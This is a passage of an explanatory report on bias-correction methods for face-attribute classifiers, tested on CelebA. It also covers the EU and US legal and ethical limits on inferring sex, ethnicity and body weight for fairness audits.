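In NH-Fair, both groups have thousands of training pictures in most of the datasets. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, from April 2026, tests what happens when one group has very few. One of its experiments uses 1,000 CelebA pictures, half of them of blond people. Only 2% of the blond people are men, which leaves eight blond men for training and two for validation. The researchers trained an ordinary hair-colour classifier on these pictures and then tried to correct it with five methods.

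DFR and Group DRO work as described earlier, except that Group DRO starts from the finished classifier. Two others, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, look for a direction v in the network's features that separates women from men with the same hair colour. P-ClArC replaces a picture's features x with

x − v(v · x) + v(v · z)

where v has length 1 and z is the average of the features for one sex. Every picture then has the same value along v, so the later layers can't use that direction to tell the sexes apart. RR-ClArC leaves the features in place and penalises the network when moving along v changes its answer.

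The fifth method, CFKD, uses an image generator to edit each picture until the classifier changes its answer. A teacher then checks whether the hair colour changed. If the edit made a blond woman look like a man but left the hair blond, CFKD keeps the label "blond" and adds the new picture to the training set, so it can create missing examples.

| Method | Worst-subgroup accuracy | Average over the four subgroups |
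|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 40.6% | 76.2% |
| DFR | 41.8% | 76.9% |
| Group DRO | 43.0% | 77.2% |
| P-ClArC | 55.8% | 77.1% |
| RR-ClArC | 66.1% | 78.6% |
| CFKD | 67.9% | 87.2% |

The test set has only 165 blond men, so DFR's gain amounts to two pictures and Group DRO's to four. DFR was retrained on just 32 pictures, eight from each subgroup, and the network already classified all of them correctly, so there were almost no errors to learn from. The researchers acknowledge that fresh pictures would probably have helped, but they wanted every method to use the same data.

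CFKD doesn't require group labels, but it relies on a reliable teacher. Here the teacher was another classifier, trained on data with equal numbers from every subgroup. A developer without group labels could not build such a classifier. A person could check the edited pictures instead, but the researchers generated four for each original, or about 4,000 for this small dataset. On one version of a cancer-detection task, worst-subgroup accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2% with CFKD.

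The researchers also tried to find the groups automatically, by clustering maps of the pixels that influenced the classifier's answers. For hair colour, the clusters often reflected background colour rather than sex, and the researchers could not get usable group labels.

### Why the results for blond men look so different

Group DRO's results in three studies show how much depends on the task and the number of examples:

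| Study | Worst-off group | Its training pictures | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | Blond men | 1,387 (0.9%) | 47.8% | 88.9% |
| Reproducibility study | Blond men | 8 (1%) | 40.6% | 43.0% |
| NH-Fair | Women | about 94,500 (58%) | 83.8% | 83.5% |

The large gain came where the correlation was strong and the worst-off subgroup was a tiny share of the data but still had more than a thousand pictures, enough for Group DRO to learn from. When a subgroup has only eight examples, giving them more weight mainly makes the network memorise them.

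The wavy-hair task has no tiny subgroup, and its label is less strongly correlated with sex than the blond-hair label is. Men make up about 19% of the people labelled wavy-haired, or nearly 10,000 training pictures, compared with 6% of those labelled blond. Women are the worse-off group, but they already have the most influence on ordinary training because they are the majority.

The no-harm rule can also hide a gain for a small subgroup. Sagawa and colleagues' Group DRO model classified more blond men correctly, but these extra men make up only about 1% of all the men in the test set. The model's overall accuracy fell, so accuracy must have fallen for at least one sex, and the model would fail the rule if judged by sex alone.

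## Is it lawful and right to infer sex or body type for the sake of fairness?

Almost every method in Tan and colleagues' benchmark needs group labels, and so does checking whether a method has closed a gap between groups. Without labels, a smile detector that misses a quarter of men's smiles can look the same as one that works equally well for both sexes. But a group label is also information about a person, and most people in face datasets never supplied it.

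IBM faced this conflict in 2019, when it released Diversity in Faces, a collection of about a million photographs from Flickr. The company wanted to make facial analysis fairer, so it added measurements of each face, a skin-colour score, and predictions of age and sex. Many of the people pictured knew nothing about it. Some from Illinois sued under a state law that requires written consent before a company collects a scan of someone's face geometry.

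### Sex, ethnicity and weight in EU privacy law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to any information about an identifiable person but gives extra protection to a few "special categories", which do not include sex or age. *Article 9 Processing of special categories of personal data* bans processing data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. The ban also covers genetic data, health data, data about sex life or sexual orientation, and biometric data used to identify someone. There are exceptions, including explicit consent. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Special Category Data* gives the same list.

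Ramineni and colleagues therefore overstate the obstacle when they describe ethnicity, sex and age as heavily restricted under the GDPR. Only the ordinary rules apply to sex and age. A developer needs a lawful basis and a stated purpose, must inform people, and may not collect more data than the purpose requires.

These rules can still prohibit a sex label. In January 2025, the EU's Court of Justice found that a French railway company did not need to know whether customers were "Monsieur" or "Madame" to sell them tickets. Checking for bias is a better reason than choosing a form of address, but a developer would still have to explain why each label is necessary. Two months later, the court confirmed that people can have a wrong record of their gender identity corrected, but they can't use that right if they don't know that a program has guessed their sex.

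A photograph is not automatically special-category data, although it usually shows something about a person's ethnic origin. Under the recital that the UK took over from EU law, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 51 UK GDPR*, photographs count as biometric data only when technical processing allows unique identification. A smile detector doesn't identify anyone, but once a developer adds a predicted ethnicity to each picture, that label reveals ethnic origin and the ban on processing special-category data applies.

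Body type is harder to classify under the GDPR, which defines health data as data about a person's physical or mental health that reveal something about their health status. A body mass index in a hospital record clearly qualifies, but it is less clear whether CelebA's "Chubby" label does, because it records a stranger's impression of a face. The Court of Justice has read the special categories of sensitive data broadly. In 2003, it treated a remark that a colleague had injured her foot as health data, and in 2022 it held that data can be sensitive even when they reveal a protected fact only indirectly. A regulator would therefore probably treat weight predictions as health data if a developer made them to find people with obesity.

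### What the AI Act permits and bans

A developer who wants to test a classifier for ethnic bias without people's consent needs another exception to the GDPR's ban. The EU's AI Act (2024) originally provided one only for suppliers of high-risk systems, such as programs that sort job applicants. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), published as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, widened this exception. The new rules took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

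The old exception, Article 10(5), has gone, and a new Article 4a replaces it. Suppliers and professional users of any AI system or model may now process special-category data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. For systems that are not high-risk, the bias must be likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Six conditions apply:

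- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- Technical measures limit reuse of the data and protect people's privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people, bound by confidentiality, have access, and the company documents that access.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
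- The company records why it needed the data and why other data would not have worked.

SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI* reports that the member states restored the test of strict necessity during the negotiations. It is unclear how regulators will apply the test to images, but it probably limits the number of labels. Detecting a five-point accuracy gap between two groups of equal size takes about 1,400 labelled pictures, so a developer could hardly justify labelling all 162,770 of CelebA's training pictures for an audit. Correcting a gap may take more labels. The fourth condition also seems to prevent a company from sending customers' photographs to another firm's vision-language model to obtain ethnicity labels.

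Article 4a permits companies to look for bias in ordinary systems but does not require them to. A company that finds bias creates evidence that it knew about the problem, so some may prefer not to look.

The AI Act separately bans some inferences from people's bodies. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* quotes Article 5(1)(g), which prohibits systems that sort individuals by using their biometric data to work out their race, sexual orientation, sex life, politics, union membership, or religious or philosophical convictions. The Act defines biometric data more broadly than the GDPR does. The data need not identify anyone, and Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #28* gives facial expressions and body postures as examples.

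Freshfields also describes an exclusion for labelling or filtering biometric datasets that a company acquired lawfully, where strictly necessary. This seems to let a developer sort training pictures by race to balance them, while a shop that sorted its customers by race would break the law. The exclusion is little help to a developer who copied faces from the web without a lawful basis.

| Attribute predicted from a picture | Special category under the GDPR? | On the AI Act's list of banned inferences? |
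|---|---|---|
| Sex | No | No |
| Age | No | No |
| Ethnic origin | Yes | Yes, as race |
| Skin tone | If it reveals ethnic origin | If used to infer race |
| Body type | If it reveals something about health | No |

### Changes to the GDPR that are not yet law

The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, and the part that would amend the GDPR is still under negotiation. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (Truth on the Market, 2026) describes one proposal, an exception for special-category data that appear incidentally in AI training. The member states announced their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White, 2026), they would allow sensitive data in AI training with new safeguards but keep the current definition of personal data,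 which the Commission wanted to change.

The European Parliament has not settled its position, so the final negotiations can't begin. Duball (2026), in *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*, reports that the commissioner responsible hopes Parliament will have one in the first quarter of 2027, while a parliamentary adviser expects it to take longer. An exception for incidental data would probably not cover a developer who deliberately predicts people's ethnicity, so Article 4a would still matter.

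### Two kinds of discrimination in US law

In American law, the problem is more how a developer uses a group label than whether they may hold one. Lohaus and colleagues explain the two main tests. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because they belong to a protected group. Disparate impact means a practice looks neutral but has a substantial adverse effect on one group.

Suppose a hiring program passed 61% of women and 33% of men. Rejected men could claim disparate impact. If the employer responded by lowering the pass mark for men only, women could claim disparate treatment. Congress banned that response in 1991 when it amended Title VII, the federal law against discrimination at work. Employers may not use different cutoff scores in employment tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, even to make up for past disadvantage. Title VII also still lets workers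 sue over disparate impact, although a 2025 executive order told federal agencies to give such cases low priority.

A network that receives only a picture might seem to avoid the ban on separate cutoffs, since nobody tells it the applicant's sex. Lohaus and colleagues build on an argument by Lipton and colleagues that this makes no real difference:

1. Suppose a picture x always reveals the person's sex s, so that s = g(x) for some function g.
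2. A rule that openly applies two standards is a function f(x, s) of the picture and the sex.
3. Replacing s with g(x) gives f(x, g(x)), which needs only the picture but makes exactly the same decisions.
4. A sufficiently flexible network can learn this function.

Lipton and colleagues also proved that the most accurate classifier that keeps the demographic parity gap within a given limit uses a separate threshold for each group. Training a network for both accuracy and parity therefore pushes it towards the kind of rule that Congress banned. The experiments with two-headed networks described earlier suggest that real networks can learn such a rule. Lohaus and colleagues conclude that training methods of this kind are likely to be unlawful in many American settings. They note that EU law allows more room for correcting indirect discrimination, the EU counterpart to disparate impact.

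### How strong is the case against fairness training?

The 1991 ban covers employment tests, so it doesn't apply to a camera that takes a photo once everyone is smiling. The conclusion also depends on the method. Lohaus and colleagues studied training for demographic parity, not methods that remove sex from a network's features. Another method, collecting more pictures of men with unusual smiles, need not give men a different threshold.

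An ordinary classifier may also apply two standards. As the second section showed, a smile detector trained on data in which most smiling people are women can need clearer evidence of a smile to classify a man as smiling than to classify a woman as smiling. Lipton and colleagues' argument applies to this detector too. A developer who adds a fairness penalty may therefore be replacing one use of sex with another. A court could still distinguish the two uses because the developer chose the second deliberately.

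In a related reply, *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Pauline Kim argues that taking race into account while building a model is not always discrimination, because nobody is entitled to the results of a particular flawed model. The Supreme Court's decision in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) gives her view some support. The court ruled against a city that threw out a promotion exam after seeing the results by race, but added that employers may consider how to make a test fair to everyone before they give it. Training a classifier looks more like designing a test than changing someone's score afterwards. But if the finished network infers each applicant's sex and adjusts the answer, the comparison with separate cutoffs is hard to dismiss.

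Inferring sex or body type for an audit is easier to defend, because labels used only to measure a gap don't change anyone's result. But the rules on measurement differ. Wang and colleagues describe a US credit rule that requires lenders to be fair without collecting applicants' race or sex. Ramineni and colleagues note that New York City's Local Law 144 requires independent bias audits of AI used in employment decisions. Under the city's guidance, auditors can't rely on inferred race or sex, so they can't use an attribute classifier to supply missing labels.

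### Where the law protects body weight

US federal law does not list weight as a protected characteristic. A person usually has to show that their weight amounts to a disability, and several federal appeals courts have required an underlying medical condition. Some states and cities go further. A 1976 Michigan law bans weight discrimination at work, and New York City has banned it in jobs, housing and places open to the public since November 2023. Washington State's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that obesity always counts as an impairment under the state's disability law.

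EU law is similar to US federal law on this point. In a 2014 case about a Danish childminder, the Court of Justice held that EU law doesn't forbid discrimination because of obesity as such, but that obesity can be a disability if it limits someone's working life over the long term. National laws can offer more protection. France, for example, has banned discrimination based on physical appearance since 2001.

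In the EU, a label for someone's weight may get the same privacy protection as a medical record, yet that person may have no legal claim if a classifier works badly for them. Sex labels may get weaker privacy protection, but people may have stronger legal protection against unfair results based on sex. In many places a developer could lawfully ignore a performance gap between body types, so the developer would have to decide on ethical grounds whether to fix it.

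### Should anyone read sex from a face?

Some critics object to inferring gender from images at all. Os Keyes (2018), in *The Misgendering Machines*, reviewed research on programs that infer gender from faces and found that almost all of it treated gender as binary. Much of it also assumed that gender never changes and is visible in the body. Keyes argues that these assumptions exclude trans people from the start. Better accuracy would not solve this, because a person's gender can't be determined from a picture of their face.

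In *How Computers See Gender*, Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019) measured how accurately commercial services infer gender, using Instagram pictures that people had tagged with their own gender. The services were correct for about 98% of pictures tagged "man" or "woman", 87% of pictures of trans women and 71% of pictures of trans men. They were wrong about every non-binary person because they could only answer "male" or "female".

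Where trans and non-binary people are a small share of the data, such errors barely affect an attribute classifier's overall accuracy. A developer who uses the classifier's labels to audit a smile detector therefore cannot tell whether the detector fails these people.

Recording how people look can still be justified. A smile detector responds to pixels, not identity, so labels for appearance are a good way to find out whether it misses smiles on masculine-looking faces. Wang and colleagues point to *Gender Shades*, which recorded skin type instead of race because racial categories change over time and between places, and people in the same category can look very different. Developers could likewise label beards or hair length, which may be closer to the cause of the errors than sex is. They should then describe the result as a gap by appearance, not by gender.

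### What happens if nobody measures?

*Gender Shades* also shows that measuring errors by group can help reduce them. In a 2019 follow-up audit, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini found that the three companies named in the original study had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by 18 to 30 percentage points. Public embarrassment probably helped, but the study could not have revealed the disparity without group labels. Auditing also improved programs that infer gender from faces, which Keyes thinks nobody should build.

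Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2021) interviewed 38 people who work on or near algorithmic fairness for *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*. Many lacked the group data they felt they needed to detect bias. Harm that nobody measures is unlikely to be corrected, but the researchers ask who defines the categories, whether people can give meaningful consent, and whether a private company should infer anyone's group at all, rather than concluding that companies should simply collect more data. A label collected for an audit could later be used for advertising or surveillance, and the people most at risk are often those the audit is meant to help.

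Asking people to describe themselves, as FHIBE's developers did, avoids many of the problems with inferring their attributes. Participants know what the data are for, and nobody has to guess their gender. For body type, volunteers could agree to have their height and weight measured, which would be far better evidence than an annotator's judgement that a face looks chubby.

Relying on consent reduces coverage. Wang and colleagues cite a figure that only 14% of teenage users share their complete profiles on Meta's platforms, and note that people applying for jobs dominated by the other sex may hide their sex for fear of discrimination. If the people with the most to fear are the least likely to answer, an audit of volunteers can miss them. Images collected with consent may also look quite different from those a company's classifier receives in use.

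Ramineni and colleagues' method of combining separate datasets needs no label for any individual, but its bounds on the gap are usually too wide to replace an audit. A reasonable compromise is to test first on data collected with consent, then label a small sample of the company's own pictures by appearance and delete the labels afterwards. This addresses the worry about permanent records better than it addresses Keyes's objection, since someone still has to judge strangers by their faces, but it avoids building a sex classifier that others could reuse.

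### Equality that helps nobody

A developer who obtains group labels lawfully and with consent can still use them badly. For example, a parity rule would allow a smile detector to become worse for women without becoming better for men.

Philosophers have long debated whether equality of this kind has any value. Derek Parfit observed that if inequality is bad in itself, it would be in one way better if everyone who can see went blind. Larry Temkin accepts this but replies that equality is only one value among several, so blinding people would still be wrong. Prioritarians instead give most weight to benefits for the worst off, and sufficientarians want everyone to have enough. Neither view gives any reason to take something from one group when nobody else gains.

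Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that fairness researchers, by measuring only the gap between groups, have adopted the strictest form of egalitarianism by default. They object to levelling down on four grounds. It harms people unnecessarily where good performance matters in itself, as in medicine. It shows a lack of equal concern, which can stigmatise groups and weaken solidarity between them. It wastes an opportunity to improve the position of disadvantaged people, which is the purpose of equality law. And most theories of justice, including many egalitarian ones, do not support it.

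The objection does not apply when one group gains what the other loses. If an employer has ten jobs to fill, for example, hiring more men means hiring fewer women. It also holds only if the better-off group's higher rate is a benefit. If a shop's camera correctly flags a larger share of the women who steal than of the men who steal, lowering the women's rate spares some women an accusation. Whether that is an improvement depends on one's view of using the camera.

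Courts have sometimes allowed levelling down. In *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971), the US Supreme Court let the city of Jackson, Mississippi, close its public swimming pools to everyone instead of desegregating them. In 2019, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Austria could not reserve a paid Good Friday holiday for members of certain churches, and that employers had to offer it to other workers until the law changed. Austria then abolished the holiday for everyone.

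Both governments withdrew a benefit from everyone, but a developer who makes a classifier worse only for women singles them out because of their sex. In a hiring program, that could be disparate treatment in the US and direct discrimination in the EU, even if the final rates are equal. Mittelstadt and colleagues say levelling down may sometimes be justified, such as when it is a step towards wider social change, but they find that fairness researchers don't do the measurement, reporting or analysis needed to justify it. A developer would at least have to show how each group fared before and after the change, not only the gap between groups.
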